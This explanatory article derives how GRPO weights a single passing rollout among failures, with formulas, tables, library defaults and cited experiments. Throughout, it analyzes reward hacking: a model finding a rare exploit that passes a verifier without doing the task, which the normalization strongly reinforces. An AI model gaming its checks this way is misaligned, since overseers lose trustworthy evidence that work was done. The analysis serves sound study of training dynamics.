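# How large an advantage GRPO gives a single passing rollout among failures, and what that does to rare exploits

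## How group-relative training turns pass or fail results into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. The model writes several answers to one prompt, an automatic check or a second model grades them, and training makes the answers that did better than the rest more probable and the others less so. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the algorithm, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it the following year to train its reasoning model R1. Researchers now use it widely for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result.

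GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group, so a passing rollout gets a small advantage when most of the others also pass and a large one when most fail. This is usually desirable, because a rare success on a hard problem is worth learning from. It becomes a problem when the rare success is a trick that fooled the check.

### Sampling and checking

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models after their first training on raw text, calls this family of methods reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These methods score answers with a fixed rule, whereas older methods train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer.

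In each training step, the model receives a prompt and writes G complete answers, called rollouts, which together form a group. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A verifier, an automatic check such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer, passes or fails each rollout. This result sets the rollout's reward, the number that training tries to raise. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the passing rollouts more likely. The next step samples new rollouts from the changed model.

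The verifier can be very simple. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave a rollout a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer to a mathematics question and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule for mathematics that requires the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program can check it. For competition programming, a compiler runs the model's code against predefined test cases. R1-Zero, the variant that DeepSeek trained without human-written demonstrations, also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags, so its rewards were not strictly 0 or 1. Binary rewards are still common in this kind of training, according to *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), and they keep the arithmetic simple because a pass is 1 and a failure is 0.

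### The score and the baseline

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is a sum, which is easier to work with. The gradient of this log-probability lists how much it changes, up or down, when each parameter of the model changes slightly. Statisticians call this gradient the score, though it is not a grade. A small step in the direction of the score makes the rollout more likely, and a small step in the opposite direction makes it less likely.

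The simplest training rule multiplies each rollout's score by its reward and steps in the resulting direction. This does raise the expected reward. Write π(o) for the probability of rollout o and R(o) for its reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(o)R(o) over all possible rollouts, and since ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient is

∇ Σ π(o) R(o) = Σ π(o) ∇log π(o) R(o).

The right-hand side is the average of reward times score over rollouts that the model samples, so a few samples give an estimate of it.

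The estimate is noisy, though. If the model always gets a prompt right, it has nothing left to learn from that prompt, but the simple rule still gives each sampled rollout a weight of 1. This makes the sampled rollouts more likely and equally good unsampled ones less likely. These updates cancel out over many steps, but not within a single step.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on which rollout came out, from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 1, every weight on that always-solved prompt becomes zero and the noise disappears. The subtraction costs nothing on average, because the average score is zero:

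Σ π(o) ∇log π(o) = Σ ∇π(o) = ∇ Σ π(o) = ∇1 = 0.

Liu and colleagues make the same argument token by token. Probabilities must add up to 1, so no parameter change can make every possible rollout more likely at once, and if all rollouts get the same weight, the expected update is zero.

The natural baseline is the model's expected reward on the prompt. For pass or fail rewards, this is the pass rate p, the probability that one rollout passes. The advantage, in its classical sense, is the reward minus this baseline, and it measures how much better a rollout did than the model usually does. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, a pass has an advantage of +0.1 and a failure has −0.9. Lambert notes that, in theory, this baseline gives the least noisy updates if it can be computed accurately. But p is unknown, and the algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate it.

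### What GRPO puts in place of the value model

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO descends from, trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the coming reward from the prompt and the answer so far. Shao and colleagues argue that this adds a heavy memory and computation burden, since the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained. They also argue that the value model is hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token while a language model usually receives its reward only at the last one.

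Their replacement is to ask the model the same question many times and take the average reward of the answers as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / σ,

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and σ is the group standard deviation, the spread of rewards within the group. Every token of the rollout carries the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a false start that the model later abandoned. The full training objective adds two brakes taken over from PPO in modified form, a limit on how much a token can gain from one batch and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

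The formula subtracts the group mean from the reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the theory of baselines covers only the subtraction. The group mean is close to a textbook baseline, but a baseline is supposed to be independent of the rollout it is applied to, and the mean includes that rollout's own reward. Lambert shows that this discrepancy is harmless, because in a group of G rollouts the centered reward equals (G−1)/G times the advantage from comparing the rollout with the average of the others. For a group of 16, that shrinks every advantage by one sixteenth and changes nothing else.

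Dividing by σ has no such justification. It multiplies all advantages in a group by a factor that is largest when the group's results are nearly unanimous. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias and removed the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO.

*DeepSeekMath* first used the formula with rewards from a trained reward model rather than a pass or fail check. Such models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so Shao and colleagues argued that a group-relative advantage suited them. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the formula but replaced the reward model with rules for mathematics, code and logic, arguing that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure) in large-scale reinforcement learning.

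### A group of eight, worked by hand

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for one prompt, and four pass. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the mean is 4/8 = 0.5. Each pass is 0.5 above the mean and each failure is 0.5 below it. Every squared deviation is therefore 0.25, and the standard deviation σ is √0.25 = 0.5. Dividing each deviation by σ gives a pass an advantage of 0.5/0.5 = +1 and a failure an advantage of −0.5/0.5 = −1.

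The update adds the scores of the four passing rollouts and subtracts the scores of the four failing ones. Whatever all eight have in common, such as a standard opening or a habit of restating the question, roughly cancels out. The parameters move in the direction of the remaining difference between the passing and failing rollouts.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so an even split gives passes and failures equal and opposite weights, while an uneven split gives the rarer result a weight of larger magnitude. If six of the eight rollouts had passed, each pass would get +0.58 and each failure −1.73. A pass's advantage grows as passes become rarer and is largest when only one rollout passes, reaching 3.87 in a group of 16.

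If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to that step's update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that such groups become more common as a model improves, because more prompts reach full marks, and that they reduce the useful signal in the batch. The system therefore keeps sampling and discards these groups until the batch is full of mixed ones, which can include a group with one pass and fifteen failures. This raised the system's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any single change the paper lists.

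### How large the groups are

The group size G appears in every later calculation, and published runs differ on it by a factor of 16.

Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 per training step. *DAPO* also uses 16 per prompt, with 512 prompts at a time, or 8,192 rollouts per model update. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a smaller study of why models call external tools when they already know the answer, uses 16 as well.

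Smaller groups are used when rollouts take a lot of compute or hardware is limited. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used groups of 8 to train models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on travel planning, where a single rollout can involve up to 60 tool calls. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) ran GRPO on a single GPU with four prompts per batch and four rollouts per prompt.

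A group size of G = 16 is a fair default for a well-resourced run. The choice depends on budget as much as on learning, since 512 rollouts can cover 32 questions 16 times each or 128 questions four times each. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, so very small groups also give a crude estimate of the pass rate. With G = 4, the mean can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

### When a pass is not a solution

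A verifier checks something narrower than the task. An answer-matching rule checks only the final number, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number passes. A test suite runs a program on a finite list of cases, and a program can pass them all without solving the problem. A rollout that passes the verifier without doing the task is called an exploit, or hack. Rule-based checks remove the weaknesses of a neural reward model, but they still allow exploits wherever a rollout can satisfy the rule without doing the task.

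GRPO computes advantages from rewards alone, so an exploit and an honest solution that both pass in the same group get the same advantage. If one of the four passes in the worked example were an exploit, it would get +1 like the other three, but those three honest solutions would still pull the model toward solving the problem. On a prompt the model cannot solve, only exploits can pass, so the pass rate p is the probability of an exploit. If a single rollout in such a group is an exploit, all the others are failures, and they raise the exploit's advantage.

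## The advantage of a single pass in a group of failures

On a prompt the model cannot solve, a rollout that finds a rare exploit will usually be the only one in its group to pass the verifier. Its advantage then depends only on the group size. For a group of 16, the advantage is 3.75 with the sample standard deviation that common training software uses, slightly below the 3.87 given earlier.

### The advantages for any pass count

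If k of the G rollouts in a group pass, and each pass gets a reward of 1 and each failure a reward of 0, the group mean is k/G. A pass is (G−k)/G above this mean, and a failure is k/G below it.

The standard deviation comes from the squares of these distances. The k passes contribute k(G−k)²/G² to the sum of squares, and the G−k failures contribute (G−k)k²/G². Both terms contain the factor k(G−k)/G². Taking it out leaves (G−k) + k, which is G, so

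sum of squares = k(G−k)/G² × G = k(G−k)/G.

The variance is the average of the squares. Dividing by G therefore gives k(G−k)/G², and the square root of that is the group standard deviation:

σ = √(k(G−k)) / G.

Dividing each distance by σ cancels the G, which leaves

advantage of a pass = (G−k) / √(k(G−k)) = √((G−k)/k),

advantage of a failure = −k / √(k(G−k)) = −√(k/(G−k)).

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give the same closed form. In words, the advantage of a pass is the square root of the number of failures per pass. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, there are three failures for every pass, and each pass gets √3, or 1.73. A failure gets the reciprocal with a minus sign, here −0.58. For a group of 16 the formula gives these values:

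| Passes k | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

The advantage drops fastest at the top of the table, where a second pass in the group, whether honest or another exploit, cuts the first pass's advantage by almost a third, from 3.87 to 2.65.

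A passing rollout's advantage depends only on the share of the group that passed. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) and *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) both write it as √((1−p̂)/p̂), where p̂ = k/G is that share. This is the weight on a single rollout. The group's total update instead grows with σ, the standard deviation of its rewards, and is small when passes are rare.

### One pass and G−1 failures

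Setting k = 1 gives the lone pass:

advantage of the lone pass = √(G−1),

advantage of each failure = −1/√(G−1).

In a group of 16 with one pass, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation σ is √15/16, or 0.242. The pass is 0.9375 above the mean, which would be its advantage without the division by σ. Dividing by σ raises that to 3.87, about 4.1 times as much. Each of the 15 failures gets −0.26.

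The group size G includes the passing rollout, so "one pass in 16" means one pass and 15 failures, and the number under the square root is the number of failures. One pass and 16 failures would make a group of 17, where the lone pass gets an advantage of exactly 4. Leaving the pass out of G makes little difference at this size, but in a group of four it would change the advantage from 1.73 to 2.

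The true pass rate p does not appear in these formulas because GRPO computes advantages from the share of passes in the sampled group. Suppose the model finds an exploit once in a thousand attempts. If GRPO used the exact mean and standard deviation of the reward, p and √(p(1−p)), the exploit's advantage would be √(0.999/0.001), or 31.6. But a group of 16 that contains the exploit has a pass share of at least 1/16, so the exploit's advantage is at most 3.87. An exploit found once in a million attempts gets the same 3.87 when it is sampled.

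GRPO can also give a pass too much weight when passes on the prompt are common. With a pass rate of 0.25, a typical group of 16 has four passes, and each gets an advantage of 1.73. About one group in twenty has only one pass by chance, and that pass gets 3.87. A lone pass is therefore weak evidence that a solution is rare, but GRPO weights it as if the group's pass rate were the prompt's true pass rate.

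### Two ways to compute the standard deviation

The derivation above divides the sum of squared distances by G, so it uses the population standard deviation. Many programs divide by G−1 instead, which gives the sample standard deviation. Rollouts lie a little closer to their own group's mean than to the model's true pass rate, so dividing by G understates the true spread, and the smaller divisor corrects for this.

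Dividing by G−1 makes the standard deviation larger by a factor of √(G/(G−1)), so every advantage shrinks by √((G−1)/G). A lone pass now gets

√(G−1) × √((G−1)/G) = (G−1)/√G,

and each failure gets −1/√G. In a group of 16 that is 15/4, or 3.75, for the pass and −0.25 for each failure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a study of how to find and penalize exploits during GRPO training, use the sample form throughout. For any pass count, they give the advantage of a pass as √((G−1)(G−k)/(Gk)), which is the earlier formula times the same shrinking factor.

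| Group size G | Lone pass, divisor G | Lone pass, divisor G−1 | Each failure, divisor G | Each failure, divisor G−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | −1.000 | −0.707 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.50 | −0.577 | −0.500 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 | −0.378 | −0.354 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 3.75 | −0.258 | −0.250 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 7.88 | −0.126 | −0.125 |
| 128 | 11.27 | 11.23 | −0.089 | −0.088 |

The choice of divisor changes the advantage by 29% in a group of two, 3% in a group of 16 and less than 1% in a group of 64. Group size matters far more, since quadrupling it from 16 to 64 roughly doubles the advantage of a single pass.

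### What the training libraries compute

As of July 2026, the GRPO code in verl, an open-source training library started by ByteDance, computes the standard deviation with PyTorch's default settings. These divide by G−1, where G is the group size, so a lone pass in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75.

The code also adds a small constant ε, here 0.000001, to the standard deviation before dividing. This prevents dividing zero by zero in a silent group, where all rewards are equal.

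The other library is Hugging Face's TRL. As of June 2026, the formula in its *GRPO Trainer* documentation divides by "std(r)" without specifying ε or the divisor used in the standard deviation. Li and colleagues trained one of their models with TRL version 0.26.2. They list an ε of 0.0001 for that run and describe their standard deviation as unbiased, with divisor G−1.

Both libraries divide by the standard deviation by default. In verl, the setting is `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, which is set to False for Dr. GRPO, according to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. The TRL equivalent is `scale_rewards=False`. With the division off, a lone pass among 16 rollouts gets the centered advantage of 0.94, and each failure gets −0.06.

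TRL has a third option, `scale_rewards="batch"`, which still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The advantage of a lone pass then depends on how the model does on the other prompts. If half of all rollouts in the batch pass, the batch standard deviation is about 0.5 and the lone pass in a group of 16 gets about 1.9. If only one rollout in 16 passes across the batch, the standard deviation falls to about 0.24 and the lone pass is back near 3.9. Batch scaling therefore doesn't prevent a rare exploit from getting a large advantage when the whole batch is hard.

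One alternative, verl's Pass@k estimator, favors lone passes even more. It gives an advantage only to the best rollout in a group, equal to the gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by the standard deviation if that setting is on. With the setting on, a lone pass among 16 gets 1/0.25, or 4, and the failures get zero. If two rollouts pass, the gap is zero and neither gets an advantage.

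### The size of the reward cancels out

If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, with a larger than b, instead of 1 and 0, the distance of a pass from the mean becomes (a−b)(G−k)/G and the standard deviation becomes (a−b)√(k(G−k))/G. The factor a−b cancels, so the advantages stay the same, as Fatemi and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues derive their formula for general a and b, which they need because their two training environments give a pass 3.5 and a failure 0.5 on programming problems, and 1.2 and 0.2 on arithmetic puzzles.

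If a developer suspects that a test suite is easy to fool and cuts the reward for passing it from 1 to 0.1, a lone exploit still gets an advantage of 3.87, because GRPO divides by σ. If advantages were only centered, the cut would make the push on the exploit ten times weaker.

The invariance also magnifies trivial differences. If one rollout in a group of 16 earns 0.51 and the others earn 0.50, its advantage is still 3.87. A small bonus for neat formatting can thus count for as much as a correct solution if it is the only difference in reward between one rollout and the rest.

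The constant ε breaks the invariance noticeably only when the reward gap is very small. For a lone pass, the sample standard deviation is (a−b)/√G, which is 0.25 in a group of 16 with a reward gap of 1. An ε of 0.0001 then lowers the advantage from 3.75 to 3.7485. If the gap is only 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.00025, and the same ε lowers the advantage to 2.68. With verl's smaller ε, the advantage would still be about 3.74.

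### The largest advantage a rollout can get

No rollout in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G−1), whatever the rewards are. This bound is Samuelson's inequality.

The proof is short. Let e be a rollout's distance from the group mean. All distances in a group add up to zero, so the other G−1 distances must add up to −e. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, each −e/(G−1), and it is then e²/(G−1). The sum of squares for the whole group is therefore at least

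e² + e²/(G−1) = e² × G/(G−1).

Dividing by G shows that σ² is at least e²/(G−1). Taking square roots and rearranging gives

|e|/σ ≤ √(G−1).

A rollout's advantage reaches the upper bound only when all the other rollouts have the same reward. A single pass among identical failures meets this condition, so it gets the largest advantage possible for a group of that size.

Li and colleagues prove that the corresponding bound for the sample standard deviation is (G−1)/√G for any ε. A positive ε makes the denominator larger, so it can only lower an advantage.

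The bound also limits how negative an advantage can be. Li and colleagues show that if one rollout's reward falls without limit while the others stay within a fixed range, its advantage tends to −(G−1)/√G and every other advantage tends to +1/√G. Suppose that in a group of eight, four rollouts pass with a reward of 1, three fail with 0 and a detector penalizes the last one 100 points. The penalized rollout gets −2.47, close to the limit, while the four passes get about +0.37 each and the three failures about +0.34. The penalty increases the group's spread so much that the difference between passing and failing nearly vanishes. Penalizing an exploit found in an audit can therefore make training reinforce ordinary failures almost as much as passes.

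### A lone failure, and groups of two

The formulas are symmetric. If all but one of the rollouts pass, then k = G−1, each pass gets 1/√(G−1) and the lone failure gets −√(G−1). In a group of 16, each pass gets +0.26 and the failure gets −3.87. On a prompt the model nearly always solves, this strongly discourages a rare mistake. It does harm if the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, because that answer then gets the most negative advantage possible.

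The symmetry also matters once an exploit has spread. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts on an unsolvable prompt use the exploit and the last one makes an honest attempt and fails. Each exploit gets an advantage of only 0.26, while the honest attempt gets −3.87, the most negative advantage possible in a group of 16.

A group of two rollouts gives a signal only when their rewards differ. Each reward then lies half the difference from the mean, and the population standard deviation is also half the difference, so the better rollout gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 (±0.71 with the sample standard deviation). Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the standard deviation in this case keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

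In a group of two, a lone pass gets no extra weight for being rare. If one rollout passes and the other fails, the pass gets the same advantage whether the prompt's pass rate is 0.01 or 0.99. With three or more rollouts, a pass gets a larger advantage when passes are in the minority.

A group of one has no spread. In that case, the main GRPO function in verl uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the rollout keeps its raw reward as its advantage.

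### Rewards with more than two levels

Many real verifiers give partial credit. The programming environment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and another 0.5 for code that compiles. A pass scores 3.5, an answer that compiles but fails the tests scores 0.5, and one that doesn't compile scores 0.

Suppose a group of 16 has one pass, eight well-formed failures and seven malformed answers. The rewards add up to 3.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 7.5, so the mean is 0.469. The squared distances from the mean add up to 10.73. Dividing by 15 and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.846. The advantages are

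- pass: (3.5 − 0.469)/0.846 = +3.58,
- well-formed failure: (0.5 − 0.469)/0.846 = +0.04,
- malformed answer: (0 − 0.469)/0.846 = −0.55.

The pass gets an advantage of 3.58 instead of the bound of 3.75 because the failures no longer all have the same reward. This loss of under 5% is the worst case for these rewards. Any other split of the 15 failures between well-formed and malformed answers gives the pass an advantage between 3.58 and 3.75. The two-level formula is therefore a good approximation here, and partial credit only slightly reduces the advantage of a lone exploit.

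The advantage of the well-formed failures, however, changes sign. Training makes them slightly more likely even though they failed the tests, because their reward of 0.5 is just above the mean. With nine well-formed failures and six malformed answers, the mean would be exactly 0.5 and their advantage would be zero. With ten or more well-formed failures, it would be negative. Training can therefore make the same failed program more or less likely, depending on how many of the other rollouts failed to compile.

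Partial credit can also produce nonzero advantages when no rollout passes the tests. With pass or fail rewards, every advantage in such a group would be zero. With three levels, a single well-formed failure among 15 malformed answers gets an advantage of 3.75, the same as a lone pass among 15 identical failures. This may be useful early in training, since it teaches the model to write code that compiles. But you can't tell from the advantage whether the rollout solved the problem or only compiled.

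GDPO, also available in verl, normalizes each part of the reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales them across the batch. In the group with one pass, eight well-formed failures and seven malformed answers, the test part gives the pass 3.75 and every other rollout −0.25. The compiling part gives +0.85 to the nine rollouts that compiled and −1.10 to the seven that did not. With equal weights and before rescaling, the pass gets 4.60, each well-formed failure 0.60 and each malformed answer −1.35. The bound of 3.75 holds for each part but not for their sum, so a rollout that is rare in two ways can exceed it.

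## Why a large advantage does not mean a large update

An advantage is the weight on a single rollout, but the training program averages the weighted scores of the whole group before it changes the model. In a group of 16, a lone pass gets an advantage of 3.87, so its weight in the average is 3.87/16, or 0.24. If eight of the 16 rollouts pass, each gets an advantage of only 1, but their combined weight is 8/16, or 0.5. The group with the lone pass therefore usually produces the smaller update, despite the larger advantage.

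### The update is σ times a contrast

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact formula for a group's update. A rollout's score is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more likely. Write s̄₊ for the mean score of the k passes, s̄₋ for the mean score of the G−k failures, and g for the update, which is the group average of advantage times score:

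g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ sᵢ.

The k passes all have the advantage √((G−k)/k), so their part of the sum is

k × √((G−k)/k) × s̄₊ = √(k(G−k)) s̄₊.

The G−k failures all have the advantage −√(k/(G−k)), so their part is

−(G−k) × √(k/(G−k)) × s̄₋ = −√(k(G−k)) s̄₋.

Adding the two parts and dividing by G gives

g = (√(k(G−k))/G) × (s̄₊ − s̄₋) = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋).

The contrast between passes and failures, s̄₊ − s̄₋, sets the direction of the update, and σ scales it. σ is largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts pass, and zero when all pass or all fail, so for a given contrast an evenly split group moves the model most.

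GRPO divides advantages by σ, and its update is still proportional to σ. Without the division, each advantage would be σ times its normalized value, and the update would be σ² times the same contrast. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its updates shrink faster as a group's results approach unanimity.

Bay and Yearick call σ "exactly the size of the training update". That is true only when the contrast has length one, as it does in the one-parameter model they use for much of their analysis. In a language model the length of the contrast varies, and it is probably larger for rare behavior. Fatemi and colleagues give a formula for the length of a token's score with respect to the logits, the raw outputs that softmax turns into token probabilities. By their formula, the length is at most 0.014 for a token the model chose with probability 0.99, and at least 0.99 for a token it chose with probability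 0.01. An exploit that appears once in a thousand rollouts must contain some unlikely tokens, which have long scores. So σ alone can understate the push on a rare exploit relative to a common solution.

### The update from a lone pass

When only one rollout in a group of G passes, σ is √(G−1)/G, which is close to 1/√G. The table gives the factor that multiplies the contrast, with and without dividing by σ.

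| Group size G | Advantage of the lone pass | Update factor with normalization (σ) | Update factor without it (σ²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 0.242 | 0.059 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 0.124 | 0.015 | 8.1 |

With normalization, going from 8 rollouts to 64 triples the lone pass's advantage but cuts its update to 37% of its former size. Without normalization, the update falls to 14%. The normalized update shrinks like 1/√G and the unnormalized one like 1/G, so the ratio of the first to the second rises with G. With the sample standard deviation that verl uses, the factors that scale the normalized update are slightly smaller, at 0.309, 0.234 and 0.123 for groups of 8, 16 and 64.

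These factors describe the average within one group, but a training step also averages over the groups in the batch. With a fixed number of prompts per step, the push from a lone-pass group shrinks as G grows, as in the table. If the number of rollouts per step is fixed instead, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so each group counts for more and the push from a sampled exploit grows with G. The lone-pass group's factor is then √(G−1) divided by the number of rollouts. In a batch of 512 rollouts, that is 0.433/128 = 0.0034 with 128 groups of four, 0.242/32 = 0.0076 with 32 groups of 16, and 0.124/8 = 0.0155 with eight groups of 64.

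### Half the weight falls on the failures

Because a group's advantages sum to zero, half of their total absolute weight makes passes more likely and half makes failures less likely. With one pass among 16 rollouts, the pass gets +3.87 and the 15 failures get −3.87 in total.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, use this total to measure update size. For pass or fail rewards, they show that the absolute advantages in a group add up to 2G√(p̂(1−p̂)), or 2Gσ, where p̂ is the share that passed. The total is 7.7 for a lone pass among 16 and 16 for an even split, and they conclude that GRPO updates too little on hard questions. But the total is an upper bound and only a proxy, because it ignores the directions of the scores. If the fifteen failures went wrong in unrelated ways, their contributions to the update point in different directions and partly cancel.

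For a rare exploit, the failures cancel almost completely on average. The mean score over everything the model might write is zero, so

p × (mean score of passes) + (1−p) × (mean score of failures) = 0.

The expected score of a failure is therefore −p/(1−p) times that of a pass. If the model finds the exploit once in a thousand attempts, the expected failure score is about a thousandth as long as the expected exploit score. The model already fails on almost every attempt at this prompt, so the average failure score is close to the average over all attempts, which is zero. Failures carry half the weight in the update, but on average nearly all the movement comes from the exploit. In a single group, the failures also add noise. If their scores are unrelated and about equally long, the mean of 15 is about a quarter as long as a single score.

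The direction of the update therefore depends mostly on one rollout, and training reinforces whatever that rollout contained, including accidental wording and false starts along with the trick that fooled the verifier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, dividing by the standard deviation raises the minimum error of a group's update estimate in inverse proportion to the prompt's reward variance. That variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.0099 at a pass rate of 0.01, so the minimum error would be about 25 times larger on the harder prompt, other things being equal. This analysis uses the true standard deviation, whereas GRPO uses the standard deviation of the sampled group. In a mixed group of 16, that is never below 0.242, so the division can magnify the squared noise by at most a factor of about 17.

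To make updates on hard questions larger, Dai and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean, instead of the standard deviation. A lone pass then gets an advantage of G/2, or 8 in a group of 16, and every mixed group has an update factor of 0.5, whatever its pass count. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this change alone raised the average score on six benchmarks from 37.7% to 38.7%. The method assumes that a hard question with a passing rollout offers "at least one correct response". If the lone pass in a group of 16 is an exploit, the change still roughly doubles the update factor, from 0.242 to 0.5.

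### A test with added failures

Adding failures to a group raises the advantage of each pass. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether this larger advantage improves training. It used about 4,300 competition problems from the MATH dataset, all of which the untrained model had solved in all eight sampled attempts. On such problems, all rollouts in a group nearly always get the same reward, so plain GRPO gets little training signal from them.

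In one variant, the training program appended m zeros to a group's eight rewards before computing the mean and the standard deviation. The zeros were only numbers, with no text behind them. Appendix E of the paper derives the advantage of each real pass, using the sample standard deviation, as

√(m(G+m−1) / (G(G+m))).

This increases with every added zero. The table gives the value for G = 8 next to the average score of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

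| Added zeros m | Advantage of each pass in an all-pass group | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.87 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.36 |

Every padded run did worse than plain GRPO, and the runs with two and eight zeros ended below the untrained model's 35.76. The results don't get steadily worse with more zeros, but there is no sign that a larger advantage helps.

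The zeros are not real rollouts, so they have no scores (gradients of log-probability), and the update cannot contrast passes with failures. All eight real rollouts get the same positive weight, and the update is that weight times their mean score. When a model nearly always passes, the expected score of a pass is close to zero, since almost everything the model writes is a pass. The mean score of the eight rollouts is then mostly sampling noise, which a larger advantage amplifies.

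The test has weak points. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, padding with three zeros scored 30.70, above all three plain GRPO runs (28.93 to 29.74). Yang and colleagues report multiple random seeds only for plain GRPO and their preferred method, so it is hard to tell how much of the padding result is chance. They also trained with AdamW, which largely cancels a uniform rescaling of the gradient, so doubling the advantage by padding may not have doubled the step size.

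A second comparison in the same paper holds the advantages fixed and changes the text of the failed rollouts. The preferred method replaces two of the eight rollouts with wrong solutions that the model wrote on request. Each of the six passes gets an advantage of 0.54, between the values for two and three added zeros. The average score on Qwen3-4B was 41.22, well above both padded runs. When the replacements were instead correct rollouts with only the final answer changed, the pattern of rewards was the same but the score was 33.38. Those rollouts contained correct reasoning but were scored as failures, so training pushed the model away from that reasoning.

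In these runs, how the passing rollout differed from the failures mattered more than the size of its advantage. This is not reassuring about exploits, because the text of a lone exploit among honest failures differs from the others in the way that earned the reward.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for added rewards, with accuracy 4 to 6 percentage points higher than GRPO's at every model size tried. Its method also inserts virtual reward samples into unanimous groups, but adjusts them according to how often advantages vanish during training. It targets all-fail groups as well as all-pass ones, whereas Yang and colleagues trained only on problems the model already solved, which may account for part of the disagreement. Artificial rewards can evidently help in some settings, so the padding test shows only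 that raising the advantage is not enough.

### Removing failures instead

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) instead discard failures. They prove that the squared length of a group's update is at most σ² times the expected squared length of the contrast, which is consistent with the exact identity. They note that σ² is largest when passes and failures are equal in number. Their system first samples eight rollouts and, if fewer than half pass, keeps all the passes and an equal number of failures.

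With one pass in eight, discarding six of the seven failures leaves a group of two. The pass's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1, but the update factor rises from 0.331 to 0.5. If the pass is an exploit, the update therefore reinforces it about 50% more strongly.

Turning off this trimming lowered the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.345 to 0.340 and raised the time per step from 19.1 to 22.9 minutes. Trimming clearly saves time, but the accuracy difference is no larger than the difference between the full system and plain GRPO on the same model, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

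Another part of the system gives a nonzero advantage to groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail, by estimating the pass rate as if the model had produced one extra pass and one extra failure. Gradients became about 1.5 times as long, but accuracy rose only from 0.318 to 0.322, so a longer update need not bring a proportional gain in accuracy.

### From the group's update to the parameters

The identity is exact for pass or fail rewards and for the first update after the model samples its rollouts. Bay and Yearick checked its consequences in a simulation of 6,000 one-parameter prompts and say the natural next test is a full language-model run. They also leave out the two parts of GRPO that restrain updates, the limit on token ratios and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

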